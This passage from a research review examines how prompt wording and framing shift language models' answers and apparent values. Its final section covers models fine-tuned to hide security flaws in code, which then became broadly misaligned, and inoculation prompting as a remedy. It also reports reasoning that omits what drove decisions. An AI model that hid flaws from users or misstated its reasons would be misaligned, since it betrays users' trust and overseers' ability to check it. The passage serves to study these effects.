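An illustration by Hu and colleagues comes closest to repeating the crime experiment on a model. It links the beast metaphor to answers about jails, caging, hunting and trapping, and the virus metaphor to answers about jobs, schools and social programmes. This matches the human results very closely, as people in the 2011 norming study also wanted to hunt and cage a literal beast.

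A close match between a model's answers and the published results is weak evidence that the metaphor guides the model's reasoning. The crime report and its results have been public since 2011, so they were probably in most models' training data, and a model that only reproduced them would give the same answers.

Bose found that how often a model conforms can depend heavily on whether the test is famous. In Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose gave models a text version of this task and a new version that replaced the lines with strings of symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of trials with the lines but only 4% with the symbols. Without that description, gpt-oss-120B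 conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, in 83% of trials with the lines and 39% with the symbols. In some of those replies, it stated the correct answer before overriding it.

A null result on the beast and virus text would be more informative than a positive one, because any memory of the 2011 paper should push a model towards the effect. A positive result would be convincing only if it also appeared with new metaphors, on issues that no published experiment has used.

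*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses many texts to compare metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases. It tests whether models draw the correct inference from them, but not whether the metaphor changes a judgment. People can understand what a metaphor implies without changing their judgment much. In the 2013 crime experiments, most people could tell which policies the beast metaphor implied, yet the metaphors had only a small effect on their choices.

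### Consistent shift or scatter?

The flip rate, the share of a model's answers that change when questions are reworded, doesn't measure whether the answers move in a consistent direction. Suppose a researcher rewords 100 questions and 30 answers change. If 28 switch from reform to enforcement and 2 switch the other way, support for enforcement rises by 26 percentage points. If 15 switch each way, overall support stays the same. The flip rate is 30% in both cases.

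Most of the human experiments can't measure flips, because each reader sees only one version of the text. They measure net shifts between groups, so a 30% flip rate in a model is not comparable with the 11-point gap from 2013.

In one experiment, polite wording raised GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, with little overall effect. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave the model 198 difficult science questions, starting the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They ran each version 100 times per question. On one question, accuracy was 61 points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. With 100 runs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 20 points, and the ten largest gaps in each direction were all bigger than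 that. Yet the share of questions that GPT-4o usually got right differed by only 4 points between the two wordings, and this difference was not statistically significant. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did 7 points better with "Please" on this measure but showed no difference on two stricter ones.

Testing only one of the extreme questions would have produced a tiny p-value and a wrong conclusion about politeness. Studies with more questions can still disagree. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that ChatGPT-4o scored 80.8% when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports the opposite tendency. Neutral or very polite prompts produced higher accuracy than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though one of the three models, Gemini 2.0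 Flash, showed no significant effect on any task.

*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, cites an earlier test of ChatGPT 4 with eight levels of politeness. The rudest prompt scored 76.5% and the politest 75.8%. The lowest and highest scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from two neighbouring levels in the middle, which is hard to explain if tone itself affects the score.

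*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In that study, 82 models voted in a scenario where an individual's interest conflicted with the group's. Option B received 4.3% of the answers in one version and 68.8% in a logically equivalent version. With 3,280 answers, sampling error is not a concern, but all the answers came from one pair of texts, so the gap might be due to something peculiar to that pair, like GPT-4o's extreme questions. According to Bose, Pagliaro studied eleven biases in eight models and found that, for most biases, the choice of prompt wording added more uncertainty than sampling did.

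### Political vocabulary

The best evidence of a consistent shift comes from Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*. They tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the part most like the one-word crime experiments, they swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", and left the rest of each question unchanged. They had preregistered the prediction that answers would move towards the side that uses the term.

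The answers shifted in the predicted direction in all ten models, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The average difference was 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Random variation can't explain a shift this consistent in direction, although its size ranged from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on Gaza.

How often the models changed sides is less certain. Swapping terms reversed the position of the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 16.9% of pairs. The rate for the three closed models was 4.2%, but they varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three of the ten tested models to grade the free-text answers. The reversal rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8%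 to 20.5% depending on the grader, so the coding of the answers affects the result, as it did with neighbourhood watches.

Contested terms also carry information. "Illegal immigrants" stresses a breach of the law, and a person who uses the phrase probably holds certain views, so a model may be adapting to that person. Another part of the study supports this explanation. When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, answers to the same question differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points between the two, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

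Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found an even larger average effect, 1.14 points, when they built a political assumption into the question. This is weaker evidence than the result from swapping terms, because in the multiple-choice part models rated their agreement with separate statements from opposing sides. Someone can agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy, but the scoring would record those two answers as a large difference in political position. The researchers accept that this part measures agreement and does not isolate a change in policy stance.

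The study also has no neutral version of each item, and instead uses questions from national election surveys as its baseline. Compared with that baseline, "pro" wording moved answers by 0.74 points and "anti" wording by only 0.23. The frames may differ in strength, or the survey questions may simply draw different answers than the study's own questions do.

### How many answers would any rewording change?

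A neutral control shows where answers start, and a plain paraphrase shows how much they move when the wording changes but the frame doesn't. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included paraphrases in a study of 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Three small open-weight models chose between two options in each scenario. Hwang and colleagues then rewrote the text to favour the option the model had not chosen.

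The stories were rewritten in three ways. Some emphasised a value, so that a post with "harmful ideology" became "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Others gave the rejected option short-term consequences and the chosen one long-term consequences. Still others described the rejected option more vividly.

| Change to the text | Flips after framing | Flips after plain paraphrase | Difference in points |
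|---|---|---|---|
| Story emphasises a value | 41% | 20% | +21 |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% | +11 |
| More vivid description | 13% | 15% | −1 |

*Averages for the three models, calculated from the published rates. Differences come from unrounded figures.*

The abstract gives an average flip rate of 28.6%, but that is the figure for Llama 3.1 8B alone. The average across all three models is also about 28%. Plain paraphrases changed 18% of answers, so most of the instability would remain without any framing.

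The comparison with paraphrases is especially important because each frame pushed against the model's first choice. With only two options, any change of answer counts as a framing success, even if the model switched at random. Hwang and colleagues could have separated framing effects from random switching by also writing frames that favoured the model's first choice. If framing works, those frames should change the answer less often than paraphrases do.

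Hwang and colleagues defend a vividness effect by pointing to decisive flips, in which the model's choice changed and the balance between the two options also shifted a lot. These were more common after vivid descriptions than after paraphrases in all three models. The rates were 8.2% after vivid descriptions and 6.1% after paraphrases for Mistral 7B, and 13.2% and 10.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama, the paraphrase rate was 1.0%, but the paper gives the vivid rate as 9.2% in one table and 3.8% in another.

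The value-laden stories changed judgments more than paraphrases did in every model, so they probably have a real effect. It is less clear that they kept the facts the same. A language model rated them highly on this, and its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones. But a moderator who reads that a post is "unsafe for people" learns something that "a contested idea" doesn't convey. The same problem applies to the largest time-frame effects, which came from medical triage. Mistral 7B changed 56% of its choices there, compared with 12.5% after a paraphrase, but whether a patient will be harmed now or in several months should affect the order of treatment.

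### Questions that name an answer

Models also tend to go along with the answer a question suggests. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on cases from law, finance and medicine, writing dozens of questions about each case without changing its facts. For one legal case that belonged in the category "courts", some versions asked whether it was a courts question and others asked whether it was a consumer question. In the multiple-choice part, the models scored between 55% and 62% on a neutral control that named no category.

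| Model | Accuracy when the question names the right option | Accuracy when it names a wrong option | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 |

*Multiple-choice questions without an added premise. The number before B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Gaps come from unrounded figures.*

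The shift is consistent, and it is very large in small models. The larger models followed the suggestion much less. They also scored lower than the small models when the question named the right option, because a model that agrees with everything gets those questions right without knowing any law or medicine.

Kim and colleagues instead emphasise that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. Each case had more than 54 such versions, and the models got between 52% and 61% of them right, when guessing would give 50%. At that accuracy, a model would almost certainly get at least one version of each case wrong, whether or not framing affected its answers.

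The form of a yes-or-no question can also shift models' moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on this effect. 404 Media illustrates the finding with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help.

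According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Cheung and colleagues gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation to four models and 285 Americans. The models were biased towards answering "no", while people were not, and the models favoured inaction more than people did. Both biases reappeared in the models when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. A version of Llama 3.1 with only pre-training had neither bias, while the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both, which suggests that fine-tuning is a cause, at least in that family of models.

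Kim and colleagues' models mostly leaned the other way, and did better when the correct answer was "yes". The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A lean toward either answer can look like a framing effect. If a rewording turns "yes" from the answer that favours a policy into the answer that opposes it, a model that tends to say "yes" will appear to switch from supporting the policy to opposing it.

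Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive even to changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Since these labels contain no metaphor or moral argument, a study of framing needs to show that its frames have a larger effect than changing the labels.

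### Headlines and sources

Companies use models to sort and moderate news, often from the headline alone. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, 30 real and 30 invented. Four Chinese models rated each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with an objective headline, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. The results were similar for real and invented events, so memory of the news coverage is unlikely to explain them.

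The models also rated loaded headlines as more misleading, but some of those headlines were misleading, so these ratings may be correct. The severity ratings are better evidence of a framing effect. Zhou and Zhang did not calculate confidence intervals that account for differences between events, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. For 29 pairs of naturally occurring headlines, the severity gap was only 0.19 to 0.54 points, so the headlines written for the experiment may exaggerate the framing that models encounter in ordinary use.

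Attaching a name or nationality to a text can have a similar effect without changing its wording. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model rated every statement without a source and with nine different sources. All four agreed less when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations.

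In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, so the label evidently changed the model's standard. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about 1 point more with statements when they came from a Chinese person. The overall shift is real but depends on the topic. Agreement also had more room to fall than to rise, because it averaged above 90% when no source was given.

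### Do models react more strongly than people?

Whether models are more sensitive to wording than people depends on the task, and few studies have given both the same material. Cheung and colleagues found that models were far more sensitive than people to the phrasing of moral questions, but Zhou and Zhang found that the two were about equally sensitive to the wording of headlines. When a headline used a negative verb, 20 people rated it 0.76 points more misleading than the objective version, while the four models' ratings rose by 0.33 to 1.06 points, averaging 0.74.

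On Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, by contrast, Bose's model showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect, from 0.62 to −0.32. There is no single human-like level of sensitivity to framing for a model to match or exceed.

Standardised effect sizes don't make results comparable, because a shift of a tenth of a point can produce a large d if a model gives nearly the same rating every time. It is safer to compare percentage points or points on the same scale, with the same texts.

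Larger models resisted suggestive questions better in Kim and colleagues' study, but newer models are not reliably steadier. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both date from 2026, yet Luna changed sides far more often in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Qwen 3.6 27B, another 2026 model, reacted more than any other model to the user's stated politics. Haiku and Flash-Lite are the small, cheap models in their families, so their results are weak evidence about the most capable models.

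In Zhou and Zhang's headline study, supplying the article along with the headline reduced the shift in severity by 54% to 80%. But when Hwang and colleagues told their three models to evaluate the options objectively, flip rates rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. Random choices would give 50%, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' choices altogether instead of making them more open to framing. Combining a prompt about core values with direct changes to the models' internal activity cut the flip rates to 13–21%, roughly what plain paraphrases had produced.

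## When does a changed answer show a changed value?

A changed answer shows a changed value only if the model now ranks outcomes differently, and would do so under other wordings and in other tasks. Most studies of reworded prompts record only the answer. An answer can change while the ranking stays the same because of chance, a habit tied to the answer format, an inference about the prompt's writer, or a new belief about the facts.

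Chance is the easiest explanation to check. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a researcher needs to run each prompt several times to see how often the answer changes without rewording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) did this with everyday moral dilemmas, collecting 129,156 judgments from four models. The less consistently a model judged a dilemma on repeated runs, the more often rewriting the dilemma changed the model's verdict (r = 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model). Most of the instability came from morally ambiguous cases.

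People's values can leave a choice open too, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, without an exact figure in mind. If the hat costs $15, they might buy it after one description but not after another, and neither choice would go against their values.

Format habits, such as a lean toward "no" or toward the first option, are also fairly easy to detect. Asking each question again with its wording reversed or its options swapped shows how much of the change comes from the habit.

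A model's inferences about the writer are harder to separate from its values. In van Nuenen's study, 37.9% of the dilemmas kept the same verdict after superficial edits but got a different one when the story was told from another point of view. The conflict was the same, but a model can treat the choice of narrator as a clue to the social situation, or to whose side the user is on.

A new belief can change an answer even more directly. A doctor who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin prescribes something else, but cares just as much about the patient's health. A model may recommend arrests instead of youth clubs once it has read that a single gang commits most of the burglaries. Readers also pick up beliefs like this from a writer's choice of words, even when the writer never states them.

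### How a frame carries information

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a rational person can respond differently to two equivalence frames. Researchers used to assume that the responses must be the same because both frames state the same facts, but a reader also learns that the writer chose one wording over the other. If writers choose differently in different circumstances, their choice is evidence about the circumstances.

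In one of their experiments, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. People tended to mention whichever color had turned up more often than expected. Listeners use this regularity. Participants with one full and one empty glass poured water between them and were then asked for either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one.

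Attitudes also affect the choice of words. When people described a research team's record, they were more likely to give its success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant, and its failure rate if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the record was identical. A manager who is told the success rate can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

The general argument is a short application of probability. Let C be a fact that matters to the decision, and suppose that a writer chooses between frames A and B. If the writer is more likely to use A when C is true than when it is false, then C is more probable after A than after B:

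P(A | C) > P(A | not C) implies P(C | A) > P(C | B)

The argument applies even more easily to the crime metaphors, which don't state the same fact. Suppose two prompts ask whether the city should pay for street patrols or youth programmes. One prompt contains the sentence "Crime is a beast ravaging Addison", and the other replaces "beast" with "virus". Suppose also that the model has one fixed goal, to prevent as many crimes as possible, and initially gives equal odds to two explanations: a few violent repeat offenders commit most of the crime, or crime is spreading among unemployed teenagers.

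The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 writers who know that repeat offenders are to blame for crime, 6 would call it a beast and 2 a virus. Of 100 who know that crime is spreading among teenagers, 2 would call it a beast and 6 a virus. Patrols would prevent 300 crimes if repeat offenders are to blame and 100 if crime is spreading among teenagers. Youth programmes would prevent 100 in the first case and 300 in the second.

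| | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that repeat offenders are to blame | 75% | 25% |
| Crimes that patrols should prevent | 250 | 150 |
| Crimes that youth programmes should prevent | 150 | 250 |
| Recommendation | Patrols | Youth programmes |

The recommendation reverses even though the goal is the same. A researcher could test whether a changed belief explains the reversal by telling the model that a coin toss had picked the word. The word would then carry no information, so both explanations for the crimes would stay at 50%, and each policy should prevent 200 crimes. The researcher could also state in the prompt who commits the crimes, or ask the model to estimate who does. If the model gives the same estimate under both wordings but its recommendations still differ, a changed belief about the offenders can't be the reason.

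There is some direct evidence that people's inferences from wording produce framing effects. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" sounds egalitarian but treats boys as the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people reports containing statements like this, reversing the order of the groups for half the readers. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at working out what a writer's phrasing implied were more likely to name the implied standard as the more skilled group.

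McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established the argument for choices like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which the wording presents both programmes as gains or both as losses. For the argument to apply there, the wording would have to carry information that favours one programme over the other. In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, 81% of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But these people could word each option separately, and most described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and lives lost.

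In models, too, missing information seems to explain only part of the effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. If models use the wording to fill in missing facts, the extra facts should make the wording matter less. The gap between the gain and loss versions shrank in most models, but in a balanced comparison it fell within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the choice in 10, and the other 6 were inconclusive. The shrinkage is also hard to interpret, because most of the details counted against the gamble and may have pushed models toward the safe option regardless of the wording.

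### What would count as a change of value

Suppose a model recommends harsher policies after reading that crime is a beast. If it has come to value punishment more, it should also be harsher about tax fraud or cheating in exams, in prompts that mention no animals, and in free text as well as multiple choice. If the change appears only in questions about Addison, it is more likely to be a response to that text.

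A change of value should also alter trade-offs. Asking a model whether safety matters, or whether liberty does, reveals little because almost any model will answer yes to both. A more informative question is how many wrongful arrests would be acceptable to prevent 100 burglaries. If the answer rises from one to five while the model's estimates of the facts stay the same, its ranking of outcomes has changed, at least for that prompt.

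Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how models trade off honesty against kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns how many stars out of five the expert would give the cake, then picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gave to informing the baker, to sparing their feelings, and to appearing honest or kind. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected directions in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and by more than the same goals did in people.

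These instructions evidently changed the trade-off, but an actor told to play a blunt critic would also choose blunter replies without changing their own values. To show a changed value, the effect should therefore persist after the frame is removed. A prompt study can test this only within a single conversation, for example by withdrawing the beast report, moving to another topic and then asking about punishment.

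Finally, a changed value should show in actions. Among people, a change in belief often fails to change intentions, and a model's statements can also differ from its choices. A researcher could test this by having the model allocate a city budget or screen parole applications without asking for its opinion. None of these tests is decisive alone, because a habit tied to the prompt's format can affect actions and a false belief can last for a whole conversation, but it is hard for a model to pass all of them unless the way it ranks outcomes has changed.

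### Do survey answers reveal stable values?

All these tests assume that the model already had a fairly stable value. Many researchers have looked for one by giving models questionnaires designed for people. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that the results can be fragile. They used the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 had instructed them to pick an answer. Without that instruction, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a usable answer to about a quarter of the statements.

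Röttger and colleagues then tried ten nearly identical phrasings on two models that usually complied. Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts" but disagreed when prompted for its "view". The models also mostly agreed with about a third of the statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text. No statement showed the opposite change, which suggests that the multiple-choice answers reflected a habit of agreeing, encouraged by the format, rather than a political view.

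Both models are now very old, but later work found similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could easily mistake an effect of option order for a cultural difference.

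Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as an option, it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries. They concluded that the ranking came from the method and was not a stable preference.

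This is a serious objection to the original claim, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. A chatbot would probably learn to answer "no preference" to such a sensitive question, whatever it does elsewhere. A ranking that appears whenever the model has to choose still needs an explanation. A test of actions, such as allocating medical aid, would be better evidence than either questionnaire.

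Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, ran the most direct test of question format, asking eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five formats. The outcomes included being shut down and losing memory between conversations, and the formats included forced choices and exchange rates. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the main analysis covers five. Of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 12.4% held across formats, and the rest depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. Hung estimates that a reliable profile of a model's preferences would require about 38 formats.

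Hung's figures measure differences between models. If all five models disliked being shut down in every format, that shared preference would be stable but would not count toward the 12.4%. The result is therefore good evidence against ranking models by their answers to one questionnaire, but weaker evidence that models have no stable preferences.

Changing the language of a question raises a similar problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open-weight models in six languages with those of native speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' explanations varied less, appealing mainly to consequences in five of the languages and mainly to duties in Hindi. Farid and colleagues concluded that language changes a model's judgments more than it changes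 the moral ideas behind them.

That is plausible, but the explanations came from only one model, and another model classified them. The low score in Hindi may also reflect a poor command of Hindi. Native speakers' judgments can differ between languages too, so a model that gave the same verdict in every language could still agree with one group more than another. So the scores don't show that a model adopts different values when it switches language.

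Some evidence also points to real consistency. The two models that Röttger and colleagues examined most closely stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side of the compass under all ten phrasings, although their exact positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction across several questionnaires. Murthy and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models with different sets of human or synthetic feedback. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the balance between honesty and kindness more than the choice of feedback did, which suggests that a model's tendencies can persist through further training.

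Larger or newer models may be more consistent, but the evidence conflicts. Hung reports that Mazeika and colleagues found preferences became more coherent as models grew, while Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* reports that Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were largely insensitive to gain-loss wording.

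Giving the same answer under two frames still isn't enough to establish a value, because the answer may depend on how the prompt describes the model. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, Bose's model almost always took the certain option in the disease problem under both wordings, which looked like a firm dislike of risk. When the prompt also described it as sceptical and independent-minded, the model took that option only about half the time, again under both wordings.

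### Does written reasoning reveal the influence of wording?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky called metaphor's influence covert partly because people who had forgotten the metaphorical word still seemed to be affected by it. A model can't forget a prompt this way, because the prompt is still part of its input when it answers. The closest parallel is checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the wording.

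Even in people, mentioning the wording is an imperfect sign of influence. Holmes and colleagues asked readers which part of the report on girls, boys and maths had influenced them most. Among those who cited the comparison between the two groups, the share who thought boys were better differed by 22 percentage points depending on the comparison's order. Among those who didn't cite it, the share differed by 42 points. But in a version about children from Montana and Wyoming, where there was no stereotype to resist, the two kinds of reader responded similarly. Some people apparently mention a phrase because they have noticed its implication and rejected it.

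*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for details that change models' decisions but rarely appear among their stated reasons. The study varied one feature at a time in job, loan and university applications, and the features it found included the applicant's command of English and the formality of the writing. In the loan task, where a sentence about the applicant's religion was varied, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same level of debt as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

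The model answered each version only once, so some flips must have been due to chance, and in those cases the reasoning left nothing out by not mentioning religion. The published p-value implies about 350 flips, roughly 220 in the direction of the overall effect and 130 against it. The difference of about 90 is a rough estimate of how many decisions the sentence about religion changed. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 of the 350 cases. Even if all 43 were among those 90 decisions, the reasoning would have left out a cause of the decision in about half of the 90.

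How often a model leaves an influence unmentioned also doesn't indicate how strong the influence was. *Lie to Me* (2026) added misleading hints to questions for 12 reasoning models, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-27B followed the hints most often, at 44.6% on average, and MiniMax-M2.5 least often, at 20.2%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the same data to compare the models' long reasoning texts with the shorter answers that users see. Among answers that matched the hint, the two texts diverged in 19.6% of cases for Qwen and 84.6% for MiniMax. So the model that followed hints most often had the visible answers that diverged least from its reasoning.

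A model's written reasoning can also be accurate without mentioning the wording that influenced its answer. For example, the word "beast" may lead a model to infer that violent offenders are to blame and to recommend patrols. The written reasoning may mention only the need to police violent offenders, which is a fair account of the decision but omits the word. Reasoning may also quote "beast" simply because the word was in the prompt. To find out whether the wording influenced the answer, a researcher has to change the wording and compare the answers.

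## Does the wording of training data change how a model behaves afterwards?

Rewording training data changes how a model behaves afterwards if it changes what the examples mean. A model trained to put security flaws in its code may also start giving harmful answers about money or politics, but it mostly doesn't if the users in its training data asked for the flaws and gave a good reason. The size of the effect differs greatly between models, training runs and test questions. Researchers have mostly varied who asks for something and why, and rarely style alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about metaphor.

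Unlike a reworded prompt, reworded training data is no longer in the model's input when it answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each desired answer more probable after its prompt. The same parameters also produce the model's answers on every other subject, so an adjustment meant for one task can change behaviour on other tasks.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

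Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. In a follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of answers to the standard test questions, which have nothing to do with code, were misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned.

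The teaching version is a good control because the model is trained on the same answers as in the original experiment. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the harmful answers on other subjects. The two versions differ in what the code implies about the assistant. In the original, the assistant betrays a user's trust by hiding a security hole, while in the teaching version it helps a teacher who asked for one. Users in the teaching dataset also word their requests and reasons in many ways, so the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

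Dubiński and colleagues retested this control with seven training runs of GPT-4.1. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers put the same questions inside a message about preparing class materials, which also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In their illustration, a model asked about gender roles in a similar format replies that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either format, and GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data gave only 0.3% in the classroom format. A legitimate reason therefore prevents most of the broad misalignment, but GPT-4.1 still shows some when prompts look like the training data.

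### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same idea as a safety technique. They left the bad answers in the training data but added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the bad behaviour, then removed it before testing. When they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a fall in such answers from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. A team in Anthropic's fellows programme developed the same method at about the same time and applied it to models that cheat on coding tests.

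Tan and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the bad answers less surprising. Fine-tuning tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln P(answer | prompt)

In a made-up example, a model writes a flawed line of code 1% of the time after an ordinary request and 60% of the time after a prompt that asks for flaws. The loss on that line is 4.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so training needs to change the model much less in the second case and is less likely to alter its general behaviour. On this account, the teacher's request in the earlier control also worked as an inoculation.

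One experiment supports this explanation particularly well. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that two characters, Bob and Alice, speak Spanish and write in capitals respectively. They then trained it on answers that were in Spanish and in capitals. When the prompt during this second training was "You are Bob", the model picked up less of the Spanish habit, much as it did when the prompt told it to speak Spanish. Nothing in the name suggests Spanish, so the prompt must have worked through what the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the habit of writing in capitals, and the reason is unclear.

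Tan and colleagues also compared two nearly identical prompts about writing code. Telling the model that the code often had a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, while telling it only that users often ask for code didn't help. This suggests that the prompt has to describe the behaviour.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from spreading, because the model learns to show the trait only when that prompt is present. A drop in misalignment therefore doesn't prove that the model treated the prompt as an excuse for the behaviour. Comparing inoculation prompts with placebo prompts can separate the two effects. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports this comparison for three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Strong inoculation cut misaligned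 answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebos. The prompt's meaning therefore seems to matter, even if part of the benefit comes from the model learning to recognise the prompt.

### When the behaviour comes back

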